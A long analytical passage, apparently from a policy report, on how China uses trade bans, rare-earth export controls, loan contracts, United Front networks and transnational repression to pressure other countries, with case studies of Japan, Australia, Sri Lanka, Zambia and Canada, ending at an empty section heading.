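China hides its trade bans largely because of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. A member may not single out another member's goods unless its own essential security is at stake, and a visit from the Dalai Lama is unlikely to qualify. If Beijing never admits to a ban, the target finds it harder to win a case or justify retaliation. *Just Do It* cites Chinese scholars who have published this point, including one who wrote in 2012 that the bans were vague for this reason. China also tends to act without warning, because it cannot easily threaten a ban it intends to deny. Denying a ban also lets China lift it without appearing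 to give in.

### Open controls since 2019

China began to build a more open set of tools in May 2019, just after the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed firms. China had no equivalent law to use in return. Two weeks later it announced its own Unreliable Entity List, and in 2021 it passed an Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In *China's New Economic Weapons*, Medeiros and Polk (2025) trace these tools to Western measures over Huawei, Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Ukraine, and to the American limits on chip exports of October 2022.

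China used its unreliable entity list cautiously at first. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which it listed in 2023, did no business in mainland China. But in February 2025 it punished a company for obeying the law at home, when it listed PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, which had stopped using Xinjiang cotton to comply with an American law against forced labour.

China still uses its older, informal methods. A researcher who examined 67 Chinese sanctions from 2019 to 2024 wrote in The Diplomat that Beijing favours formal measures against the United States and its allies and informal ones against everyone else.

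Meanwhile, the WTO became a weaker constraint. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges. According to a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Beijing has also lost faith in the trading system and noticed how little the United States suffers for its own frequent sanctions. China became more willing to punish openly as the risk of legal retaliation shrank, although American controls had also given it a reason to.

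### Which acts bring punishment?

Sorting the 31 episodes in *Just Do It* by cause gives the following counts.

| Trigger | 1990–2009 | 2010–2023 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 3 | 8 | Lithuania, 2021 |
| Meetings with the Dalai Lama | 4 | 3 | Mongolia, 2002 and 2016 |
| Disputed islands and reefs | 0 | 3 | Philippines, 2012 |
| Dissidents and human rights | 0 | 4 | Norway, 2010 |
| Missile defence | 0 | 1 | South Korea, 2016 |
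| Treatment of Huawei | 0 | 2 | Australia, 2019 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 0 | 1 | Australia, 2020 |
| North Korea's weapons | 2 | 0 | North Korea, 2006 |

Every episode before 2010 concerned Taiwan, Tibet or North Korea's weapons, but only half of those since have. The 2020 dispute with Australia was the furthest removed from China's traditional concerns. Australia had called for an international inquiry into how the pandemic began, which did not threaten any country's territory, and China responded with heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and informal bans on Australian coal and lobsters.

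Some of this widening reflects new kinds of dispute, such as those over bans on Huawei, which no country was imposing in 1995. China's market was also too small then for its loss to hurt other countries much. The early counts are probably too low, because researchers have to infer Chinese bans that nobody admits to. In *Measuring Chinese economic sanctions 1949–2020*, Zhang and Shanks (2025) identified 135 episodes in which China imposed or threatened sanctions, and over 70 per cent of the cases in their dataset were missing from earlier ones.

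Even on the longer list of triggers, China's complaints mostly concern its own territory, security or reputation. The only episodes in *Just Do It* about who should govern the target were Beijing's attempts to sway elections in Taiwan.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

In most of these disputes China refused to buy something, and the seller could look for another customer. Rare earths are different because buyers have few other suppliers. In 2024 China mined about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and did about 91 per cent of the world's refining, according to RSIS.

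In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements. The resulting shortages spread well beyond the United States, and the Japanese carmaker Suzuki had to stop making its Swift model. In October China added five more elements and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States had long used the same kind of rule for semiconductors.

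Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff, but at the end of the month he and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year. Washington halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the opioid fentanyl and suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Wong and Jennings, in *China and Japan aren’t talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, credit the mineral controls with helping bring about the truce.

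China can still reimpose the restrictions it suspended. In November 2026 it extended the suspension only to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires. It also postponed until 27 January a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military still apply.

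This episode is the best available test of how Beijing uses a near-monopoly. Beijing used the controls quickly, accepted harm to bystanders, and won relief from a technology restriction that Washington had justified on security grounds. Its public demands mostly concerned the trade dispute, and Trump said afterwards that Taiwan had not come up in Busan. But the United States could retaliate with tariffs and controls of its own, which most countries could not do.

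### Japan, November 2025 to November 2026

Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, met Xi on 31 October 2025 and agreed to seek stable relations. On 7 November she told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan, or a naval blockade of it, could create a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition under which Japan may fight alongside an ally. Japanese officials had long thought so, but earlier prime ministers had avoided saying it in public.

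Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* lists China's next steps. China demanded a retraction of the prime minister's remarks on 13 November and advised its citizens the next day not to visit Japan. On 19 November it told Tokyo that Japan's procedures for exporting seafood were insufficient, in effect renewing a ban it had partly lifted a few months earlier.

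China's earlier measures were familiar, but on 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to Japanese military users and for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. This went against the forecasts of former American officials and China analysts, who expected Beijing not to restrict rare earths, according to The Japan Times (2025). In February China barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put another 20 under closer scrutiny. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* notes that China had previously used its mineral controls mainly in trade disputes, but this time tied them to Taiwan.

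The figures below are Chinese customs data reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%*, China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

| Material | Period in 2026 | Chinese exports to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium (used in chip-making equipment) | January to September | 18 tonnes, down from 887 a year earlier |
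| Dysprosium and terbium (used in strong magnets) | January to June | None |
| Rare-earth magnets | July | Down 52% on a year earlier |
| Rare-earth magnets | August | Down 17% on a year earlier |
| Rare-earth compounds | August | Down 48% on a year earlier |
| Unwrought tungsten | August | Down 95% on a year earlier |

China was clearly singling Japan out. Total Chinese yttrium exports fell by only 26 per cent, and those to Germany and South Korea rose. But the embargo may have been less complete than the table suggests. Japanese import data in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026) imply that some Chinese dysprosium arrived in March and April. The figures may differ because the two governments classify dysprosium differently. China also kept exporting light rare earths to Japan. The Straits Times suggests that Beijing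 applied enough pressure to hurt Japan but not enough to provoke Washington.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman gave another reason for the export controls, saying they were meant to stop Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to get nuclear weapons (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026). That reason fits a ban on military sales better than it fits the seafood ban or the demand that Takaichi retract her remarks.

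Japan has coped so far. It had been reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China stopped shipping them to Japan for nearly two months during a dispute over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. It still got 63 per cent of its imported rare-earth metals from China in 2024, according to CSIS. Companies have used up stockpiles and turned to scrap, and the chairman of Sumitomo Electric, a big tungsten buyer, has called for talks with Beijing if the shortage continues. Tourism has suffered less. Total visitor numbers fell by only 2.5 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, despite a sharp drop in arrivals from China, according to *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship* (Ganglani, 2026).

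Takaichi said in January that Japan would not automatically join a war over Taiwan, but she has not retracted her original remarks. She shook hands with Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, but they held no formal talks. The restrictions on Japan remain in force.

### Does the pressure work?

Reynolds and Goodman, in *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, studied eight cases since 2010 and concluded that Chinese economic coercion "simply is not very effective". The outcomes mostly support that conclusion. Lithuania kept its Taiwanese office. Australia never withdrew its call for an inquiry, and its exporters found other buyers for much of what China refused. China kept buying Australian iron ore, which it could not easily replace, and lifted its bans after Australia elected a new government in 2022.

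South Korea kept THAAD but made some concessions. In October 2017 it said it was not considering more THAAD units, would not join America's wider missile-defence network, and would not turn its security cooperation with Japan and the United States into a military alliance. Mongolia made a clearer concession. After the Dalai Lama visited again in 2016, China postponed talks on loans and charged extra fees at the border. About a month later, Mongolia's foreign minister said his government would not invite the Dalai Lama again.

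RSIS argues that China punishes states mainly to send a signal to other governments, and that it accepts lost trade and a worse reputation to do so. On this view, Takaichi's refusal to back down matters less than whether leaders elsewhere decide to say nothing about Taiwan.

The economic cost to a target can be substantial but tends not to last. Fuchs and Klann's *Paying a visit* (2013) used trade data from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008 to study the effect of political leaders' meetings with the Dalai Lama. They estimated that a country's exports to China fell by 8.1 or 16.9 per cent, depending on the method, after its head of state or government met him, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China's big economic stick* (2011). The effect faded within about two years of a meeting and appeared only from 2002 onwards. The Diplomat's *The Dalai Lama Effect* (2010) quotes an analyst who thought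 that Chinese companies might have been cutting trade on their own initiative.

China seems to have deterred some governments without punishing them. South Africa is not among the 31 episodes, but in 2011 it delayed the Dalai Lama's visa until he cancelled a trip to Archbishop Desmond Tutu's eightieth birthday party. South Africa also wanted Chinese investment, so fear may not have been its only motive. Datasets of sanctions leave out cases in which a minister drops a meeting after the Chinese embassy privately objects, so they over-represent governments willing to resist.

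Almost any failure could be excused with this argument, though. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, first mentioned Taiwan in a summit statement in 2021, the year after China began punishing Australia. Takaichi also spoke out despite knowing what had happened to Japan in 2010. Deterrence has probably worked best where governments lose little by complying, as when they avoid meeting the Dalai Lama, and worst where a government thinks its own security is at stake.

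### How American sanctions compare

The United States sanctions more countries than China does and has long had the most extensive tools for doing so. Many of its measures target China. Chorzempa, Lovely and Wan found in *The rise of US economic sanctions on China* that the first Trump administration put three times as many Chinese organisations on sanctions and export-control lists as the previous four administrations had, and that the Biden administration added even more.

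The United States often demands more through sanctions than China does. It has used them to try to bring down governments in Cuba and Venezuela, end Iran's nuclear programme and make Russia stop its war in Ukraine. China has usually wanted a foreign government to cancel a meeting, withdraw a remark or reverse one decision, and its bans have seldom done lasting damage to a whole economy.

But the United States generally points to what the target has done to its own people or to other countries, whereas China often punishes democracies for what their politicians say or whom they host. The difference isn't absolute, since in 2025 Trump imposed a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro.

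### If other countries depended on Chinese AI

Withholding AI could hurt more than withholding minerals. Japan could run down its mineral stocks and recycle scrap, but a country whose banks and hospitals ran on AI hosted in China would have no stockpile. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and keep them, so a country that China cut off could keep using an old version. It would still lose access to newer models and to Chinese data centres.

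AI could also make existing controls easier to enforce. Officials find it hard to tell whether a magnet will end up in a missile or a washing machine. Software that tracked parts through thousands of suppliers might make it practical to apply the October 2025 rules to goods made abroad, or to cut off only the companies a particular minister cares about.

Australia, Lithuania and Japan held out against China because they could withstand its punishments. If China dominated AI, its demands might stay as narrow as they are now, and a prime minister in Takaichi's position would still only have to retract a few sentences. But the range of acts China punishes grew after 2010, when its market had become large enough that losing access to it would hurt. If that range grew again, governments with no other AI supplier would have to guess what might offend Beijing next, since China seldom announces its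 punishments in advance.

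## Has Chinese lending been used to control borrowers?

Beijing can also pressure governments that owe it money. China's state banks have lent heavily abroad since the early 2000s. In 2013 Xi launched the Belt and Road Initiative, which funds ports, railways, power plants and other projects across the developing world, mainly through Chinese loans. Critics argue that Beijing lends poor countries more than they can repay so that it can take their assets or dictate their policies. What China asks of governments that cannot pay their debts is useful evidence of how it treats states that can do little to resist.

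### How a typical loan works

Two state-owned banks, the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) and the China Development Bank (CDB), make most of China's loans to foreign governments. The borrowing government usually hires a Chinese company to build the project the loan funds, and the bank often pays the company directly. The government typically has three to five years before it must start repaying the principal, and 15 to 20 years to repay everything, according to the Lowy Institute's *Peak repayment* (2025).

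Riskier borrowers often have to provide security. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) describes a $1 billion loan that CDB made to Ecuador in 2010. Ecuador had to spend a fifth of the money with selected Chinese contractors. Its state oil company also agreed to sell at least 15,000 barrels of crude oil a day to PetroChina, a Chinese state company. PetroChina's payments for the oil went into an account at CDB in China. CDB could take from that account whatever Ecuador owed it on this or any other loan. The oil company could withdraw money only as a separate agreement allowed.

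*How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found that almost half of China's lending to public borrowers in developing countries between 2000 and 2021 was backed by collateral. These loans came to about $420 billion across 57 countries. Foreign currency passing through accounts that the lender controlled secured 79 per cent of this amount, while land and buildings secured only 5 per cent. Cash is better collateral for a lender than a port because the lender can take it without going to court or finding a buyer.

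This arrangement leaves the borrower less free to spend. In 14 mostly poor commodity exporters, the balances in these accounts averaged more than 20 per cent of annual payments on foreign public debt. Some of the money stays out of the government's reach for many years.

### From lender to debt collector

AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, has produced the fullest count of Chinese lending. Its latest report, *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), records $2.2 trillion in loans and grants between 2000 and 2023. Much of this was unrelated to the Belt and Road. The United States received the most of any country, more than $200 billion, and the share going to low-income and lower-middle-income countries fell from 88 per cent in 2000 to 24 per cent in 2023.

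Developing countries now pay China much more than they receive from it in new loans. According to the Lowy Institute, new Chinese state-backed loans to them peaked at over $50 billion in 2016 and have since fallen to around $7 billion a year. Their payments to China were due to reach $35 billion in 2025 and stay high for the rest of the decade. Of the 2025 total, $22 billion was due from 75 of the world's poorest and most vulnerable countries.

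Parks and colleagues at AidData call the collapse of Chinese lending a myth, and count $141 billion in loans and grants in 2023. AidData and the Lowy Institute are mostly measuring different things. Lowy uses the public debts that developing countries report to the World Bank, while AidData also counts loans to rich countries and private companies.

Borrowers' own reports also omit much of China's lending. The economists Sebastian Horn, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch estimated in 2019 that about half of China's lending to developing countries did not appear in the main international debt statistics. Such hidden debt can make a country look safer to other lenders than it is.

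### What the contracts allow

Few outsiders had read a Chinese loan contract before *How China Lends* was published. It examines 100 such contracts, signed between 2000 and 2020 with 24 countries and worth $36.6 billion, and compares them with 142 contracts between Cameroon and other lenders. Many of the Chinese contracts mention the Paris Club, a group of mainly Western governments that renegotiate debts together.

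| Term | How common in the Chinese contracts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | All signed after 2014 | Stops the borrower disclosing the terms, and sometimes the loan itself, unless the law requires it |
| Special account | 30% | Gives the lender cash it can take if the borrower defaults |
| "No Paris Club" | About three-quarters | Commits the borrower to keep the debt out of joint renegotiations |
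| Cross-default | 98% | Lets the lender demand full repayment if the borrower defaults on another loan |
| Harm to Chinese interests | About half of CDB contracts | Lets CDB demand full repayment if the borrower acts against a Chinese entity in the country |
| Broken diplomatic ties | All CDB contracts | Lets CDB demand full repayment if the borrower and China cut relations |
| Change of law or policy | Over 90% | Lets the lender cancel after significant changes in either country |

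Some of these terms are ordinary. Every commercial loan in the comparison group had a cross-default clause, and two contracts from India's export-import bank had a similar clause about diplomatic ties. But a policy-change clause gives more power to a state bank than to a private one, because the government that owns the bank can make the change that triggers the clause. The sample is small, covering about 5 per cent of Chinese lending by value and only eight CDB contracts.

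Gelpern and colleagues give two examples of CDB using these terms, though they did not systematically study how lenders enforce them. When journalists released a video revealing the terms of an oil-backed loan to Ecuador, CDB demanded that the government investigate the leak and hinted that it might withhold future loans. In Argentina, a new government cited environmental concerns when it tried to cancel two dams that Chinese banks were financing with a $4.7 billion loan. CDB threatened to cancel a separate $2 billion railway loan, as its contract allowed, and Argentina quickly reversed course.

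Argentina is the clearest case of a Chinese lender changing a borrower's domestic policy. But the China Development Bank (CDB) was defending a Chinese project to build two dams, and many foreign investors would have wanted the same result. Unlike them, CDB could threaten to withhold funding for a railway if Argentina cancelled the dams.

### Hambantota and the "debt trap"

Sri Lankan politicians had wanted a port at Hambantota, on the island's south coast, long before China offered to finance one. China Eximbank lent $307 million for the first phase in 2007 and $757 million for further work in 2012. President Mahinda Rajapaksa, whose home district is Hambantota, opened the port in 2010, but few ships used it and it lost money.

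Rajapaksa lost power in 2015, and the next government was short of dollars. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, in 2016 it unsuccessfully asked Japanese and Indian firms to lease the port and lobbied hard in China. A Sri Lankan minister said the prime minister had asked Xi for financial aid or for China to take a majority stake. Xi declined but promised to help find an investor. In July 2017 China Merchants Port, a state-owned company, agreed to pay $1.12 billion for a 99-year lease, and took over the port that December.

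Earlier that year the Indian commentator Brahma Chellaney had coined the term "debt-trap diplomacy". He argued that China deliberately lends countries more than they can repay in order to extract assets and extend its navy's reach (summarised in E-International Relations). Senior American officials soon made similar charges, and Hambantota became the standard example (Ferchen 2019).

The American scholars Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire reject this account in *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' is a myth* (2021), and the details of the deal mostly support them. China did not cancel the port loans in exchange for the lease, so Sri Lanka still owed them. Sri Lanka used the payment from China Merchants to build up its foreign reserves, which it needed mainly because of its debts to other creditors, including private bondholders. *Debunking the Myth of 'Debt-trap Diplomacy'* (Jones and Hameiri, 2020)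 also disputes that the Belt and Road follows a geopolitical master plan, and emphasises how governments in borrowing countries shape its projects.

The rebuttal is strongest on what China intended when it made the loans, but it does not settle what China gained from the result. A Chinese state company now runs a port near one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In August 2022, a few months after Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt, a Chinese satellite-tracking ship docked there despite Indian objections. Sri Lanka had first asked China to postpone the visit. But it later barred all foreign research ships for a year, which suggests that its government still decides who may use its ports.

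Laos may be a case in which China gained an asset because of a borrower's debt. China is the country's largest creditor, and in 2021 the heavily indebted government gave a majority Chinese-owned company a 25-year concession to run its high-voltage power grid. There is no public proof that Beijing demanded this, but Laos had few other ways to raise money.

### When borrowers cannot pay

China often lends troubled borrowers more money. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort*, by Horn, Parks and colleagues, counts about $240 billion in rescue loans between 2000 and 2021. About $170 billion came through swap lines, in which China's central bank exchanges its currency for another central bank's and the two later reverse the exchange. Distressed countries have repeatedly postponed the reversal, turning short-term loans into long-term ones. The share of Chinese lending going to countries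 in distress rose from under 5 per cent in 2010 to 60 per cent in 2022, according to the Kiel Institute's *Belt and Road bailout lending reaches record levels*.

China makes these rescue loans secretively, at relatively high interest, and almost entirely to countries that already owe Belt and Road debts. Middle-income countries usually receive new money, while the poorest more often get extra time to repay. Middle-income countries owe Chinese banks the most, so rescuing them also protects the banks.

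Zambia's default tested how China behaves when it cannot avoid a loss. Zambia stopped paying its bondholders in November 2020. They refused to keep negotiating, saying they knew too little about what Zambia owed China. Zambia then applied for debt relief under the Common Framework, a new arrangement in which China and other members of the G20 group of large economies agreed to coordinate with the Paris Club.

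In June 2023 Zambia's official creditors agreed to restructure $6.3 billion, about $4.1 billion of it owed to China. They lowered the interest and gave Zambia until 2043 to repay, but did not reduce the principal. Zambia settled with its bondholders only in 2024.

China did not take over a Zambian mine or railway in exchange. It also joined the kind of collective process that borrowers agree to avoid under its "No Paris Club" clauses. But Beijing treated CDB as a commercial lender, which kept CDB's loans out of the official deal. Zambia also spent years cut off from most new borrowing. The Lowy Institute compares China's general approach to that of Western banks in the 1980s, which kept extending bad loans to Latin America and elsewhere to avoid admitting losses.

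### What borrowers gave politically

China's clearest political condition on its loans concerns Taiwan. Under its clause on broken diplomatic ties, CDB could demand immediate repayment in full from a borrower that switched recognition to Taipei. China also rewards governments that switch the other way. The Lowy Institute notes that Honduras, Nicaragua, Solomon Islands, Burkina Faso and the Dominican Republic all announced new Chinese loans within 18 months of cutting ties with Taiwan. Beijing has occasionally used loans to enforce its other red lines, as when it postponed loan talks with Mongolia after the Dalai Lama's visit in 2016.

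The evidence on UN votes is much weaker. The economist Axel Dreher and his co-authors found that African governments that vote with China at the UN tend to receive more Chinese aid, but that commercial interests better explain China's less generous loans. This correlation could mean that China buys votes, rewards friendly governments, or cooperates more with governments that share its views. None of the contract terms that *How China Lends* describes requires a borrower to vote with China.

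Military access is also hard to trace to debt. Djibouti, the site of China's first overseas base, borrowed heavily from China for a railway, a port and other projects. But Djibouti also hosts American, French and Japanese forces and charges them rent, so it had a reason to accept a Chinese base even without the loans. There is no public record of Beijing offering debt relief in return for the base.

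A lender can have political influence without making demands. The Lowy Institute suggests that many heavily indebted African governments avoid upsetting China because they fear losing future loans, trade and investment. As with trade sanctions, a search for Chinese threats would miss such cases.

### A creditor with the upper hand

China's lenders have pursued repayment much more consistently than they have tried to acquire assets or direct policy. They take control of export revenue before a crisis begins, and they would rather give borrowers more time than cancel debt. When they do interfere in policy, it is usually to protect Chinese projects or enforce Beijing's position on Taiwan. Most of this is closer to how a tough bank behaves than to how an empire does, although few banks can make loans conditional on a country's foreign relations.

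China may have shown this restraint partly because a creditor can do little to a sovereign state. It could not force Zambia to pay, for example. Borrowers can also turn to the International Monetary Fund, bond markets or other governments. A China with AI superiority might face less competition from other lenders, and threatening to withhold AI from a borrower could secure repayment better than an escrow account does.

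AI could also make the existing contracts easier to use. A lender that could track a borrower's exports and tax receipts as they came in would know sooner when a government was hiding money or favouring another creditor. Many contracts already let Chinese banks demand full repayment over changes in policy. The banks have seldom been known to do so, perhaps because they lose money if the borrower defaults in response. If China no longer cared much about those losses, it could use the same clauses to punish a far wider range of decisions.

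## What does China do covertly inside other countries?

Besides putting pressure on governments through loans, bans and patrols, the CCP tries to influence people in other countries, including politicians, community leaders, students and its own exiled critics. It does much of this openly. The covert part is hard to measure because Beijing denies nearly everything, and most of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies, technology companies and campaigners, who all have some reason to stress the threat.

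### How United Front work operates

United Front work is the CCP's organised effort to win over or neutralise people and groups outside the party. The United Front Work Department coordinates it and answers to the party's Central Committee. Party committees down to district level have similar departments. Other bodies share the work, including a national advisory assembly and a federation for Chinese people who have returned from abroad. The United Front Work Department also oversees China News Service, a news agency with dozens of foreign bureaus.

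Most of the Chinese Communist Party's united front work goes into managing possible opposition inside China, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Overseas United Front Work* (2018). Abroad, it concentrates on people of Chinese descent. In the 1980s the party mainly wanted their investment, and from the 1990s it also wanted their scientific knowledge.

United Front departments run and fund some overseas groups. More often they win over independent ones, as CSET's *How China's United Front System Works Overseas* explains. *Harnessing the People* (Yu, 2026) describes the usual steps. Officials choose a promising association, such as a hometown club, and invite its leaders to China. They support it for months or years, and the party's views begin to appear at its events. Then they ask for favours, which may start with a protest against a visiting Taiwanese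 president and end with harassing the party's critics. When Lai Ching-te, then Taiwan's vice-president, passed through the United States in August 2023, hundreds of organisations declared their "strong opposition". Groups promoting "peaceful reunification" with Taiwan repeat statements from a council in China while presenting themselves as grass-roots bodies, according to The Strategist's *How CCP's 'peaceful reunification' bodies push its line globally* (2026).

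Yu found more than 2,000 organisations with United Front links in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany. Her criteria are broad, and a group qualifies if it has attended an event alongside United Front representatives or belongs to the network of another qualifying group. Many of these groups mainly hold festivals or teach calligraphy, and Yu notes that not all their members have direct contact with the CCP. She calls the groups "latent capacity", which seems right. Her total estimates how many groups Beijing could ask for help, and far fewer may have given any.

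Most of this activity is legal, and many countries court their emigrants. Marie-Josée Hogue, a Quebec judge, led Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference and had to decide where lawful influence ends. Her *Final Report* (2025) counts an activity as interference if it harms Canada's interests and is clandestine, deceptive or threatening. An ambassador may therefore openly lobby a politician as hard as he likes, but may not secretly pay someone else to do it. The test is hard to apply to a club whose leaders sincerely agree with Beijing, since Canadians are free to hold such opinions.

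### What Canada's inquiry found

Hogue examined the 2019 and 2021 general elections, hearing more than 150 witnesses and reading classified documents. She named China the most active source of interference in Canadian democracy, ahead of India.

One suspected case occurred in 2019, in the contest to become the Liberal Party's candidate in Don Valley North, a Toronto district. Intelligence reports suggested that buses had brought in international students to support Han Dong, and that people tied to a Chinese proxy had given them false documents so they could vote. Chinese officials had allegedly told the students that their visas depended on supporting him. Dong, who won, denies any involvement, and Hogue did not rule on what happened.

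In 2021 Chinese-language media claimed that Canada's Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, would ban the messaging app WeChat. They also falsely claimed that a register of foreign agents proposed by Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament, would require anybody with ties to China to register. Chiu lost his seat. Election investigators found signs that Chinese officials had directed a campaign against the Conservatives, but not enough evidence that anyone had broken election law. Jenny Kwan, a left-wing member of parliament critical of Beijing, stopped receiving invitations to some Chinese community events. She also found that constituents were afraid to vote for her because of their relatives in China.

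Hogue concluded that the Liberals would have won both elections anyway. Interference might have changed the result in a few districts, but nobody can prove it, because votes are secret. She found no "traitors" in parliament and knew of no federal law or policy that had changed because of foreign interference. She thought the greatest harm might be the public's loss of confidence, which came partly from incomplete media reports based on leaks.

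She also warned against trusting intelligence too readily. Officials gave her a list of seven major suspected cases, covering all countries and not only China, then withdrew one after public records contradicted a significant part of it. China says it does not interfere in Canada's affairs.

### Cases in Australia and Britain

Courts demand better evidence than intelligence agencies do, and prosecutions have had mixed results. The first person convicted under Australia's 2018 foreign interference law was Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne businessman with United Front links. In 2020 he arranged for a government minister to help present a donation of A$37,450 to a hospital. Prosecutors argued that he was cultivating the minister for Beijing's benefit. A jury convicted him in 2023 of preparing an act of foreign interference, and a judge sentenced him to two years and nine months. The law covers preparation,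 so prosecutors did not have to show that he had influenced anybody.

Other investigations did not lead to charges. In 2020 Australian police searched the home of Shaoquett Moselmane, a state politician, in an inquiry into Chinese influence, but they never charged him.

In Britain, prosecutors accused Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, of passing information to China. Both men deny the charges. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025, shortly before the trial. They said the government had not supplied the evidence they needed to show that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences.

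Britain has also acted without criminal trials. In 2022 its domestic intelligence service, MI5, warned members of parliament that Christine Lee, a solicitor and political donor, was working covertly with the United Front Work Department. She denied it, and police did not charge her. A tribunal rejected her complaint against MI5 in 2024. That year another tribunal upheld a ban on Yang Tengbo, a businessman who had become close to Prince Andrew, entering the country. He also denies wrongdoing. These rulings required much less proof than a conviction would.

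### Pursuing critics who have left

A government commits transnational repression when it intimidates or punishes its critics living abroad. The American group Freedom House counts only direct, physical incidents, such as assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. Its *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* attributes 272 incidents between 2014 and 2024 to China, or 22 per cent of the world total. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* puts China's total at 319 by the end of 2025.

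That increase may exaggerate how much happened in 2025. The world total rose by 156 between the two reports, but *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan 2026) records only 126 new incidents that year, so the other 30 must be earlier cases added later. Most of China's new cases may also come from a single decision by Thailand, which sent 40 Uyghur men to China in February 2025 after holding them for over a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said this had helped his country avoid "retaliation from China". Uyghurs were involved in more than a fifth of all incidents in the database, according to NewEurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*, which would make them a large majority of China's targets.

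The count leaves out much of the most common form of pressure, which is on relatives in China. Police may visit a student's parents and ask them to make her stop protesting abroad. For *China Targets*, a 2025 investigation, journalists interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Beijing had targeted, and about half said officials had intimidated their families at home. The interviewees were not a random sample. Pressuring relatives takes little effort and leaves little trace in the country where the critic lives.

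Hong Kong's police have made some threats publicly. Since July 2023 they have offered rewards for the arrest of 34 activists abroad, in many cases HK$1 million (about US$128,000) per person. The police accuse them largely of speeches, lobbying and organising that are legal where the activists live. In 2025 neighbours of some activists in Britain and Australia received anonymous letters about the rewards. Nobody has publicly established who sent the letters.

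In 2022 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders identified 102 unofficial Chinese police posts in 53 countries. China said they were volunteer centres that helped its citizens renew driving licences and other documents. Many probably did that, but some also helped police find people or persuade them to return to China. One of two men accused of running a post in Manhattan pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to act as a Chinese agent. Beijing says it is pursuing criminals, and some of the people it has pressed to return probably were corrupt officials or fraudsters, but the posts bypassed the extradition procedures that other countries have for such cases.

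### Online campaigns with few readers

Chinese influence campaigns produce a lot of material that hardly anyone reads. The best inside view comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit internal reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary of one dissident, posed as American immigration officials to frighten another, and filed thousands of complaints against a third to get his account restricted.

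OpenAI could not confirm all of this, and officials may exaggerate their success to superiors. But OpenAI found online activity that closely matched several of the claims. By the reports' own count, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. In October 2025 the same user asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised China's conduct in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without it, but its YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each.

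GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that four of the ten operations OpenAI disrupted in one three-month period probably came from China. One of them targeted a Taiwanese strategy game that lets players fight the CCP.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns about American technology policy. In one, operators posing as Americans complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI rated the activity lowest on a six-point scale of impact. OpenAI needs data centres itself, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing, although it acknowledged that the public concerns were genuine.

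A Russian operation that set up a fake think tank in Latin America did much better. It hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and drew comments from politicians in several countries. It was the first operation OpenAI rated as high as five, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

These measurements may miss China's most effective propaganda because they mostly cover Western platforms, while many emigrants get their news from WeChat and Chinese-language outlets. When Chiu tried to correct the claims about his register in 2021, those outlets did not carry his replies.

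### Hacking for secrets and for war

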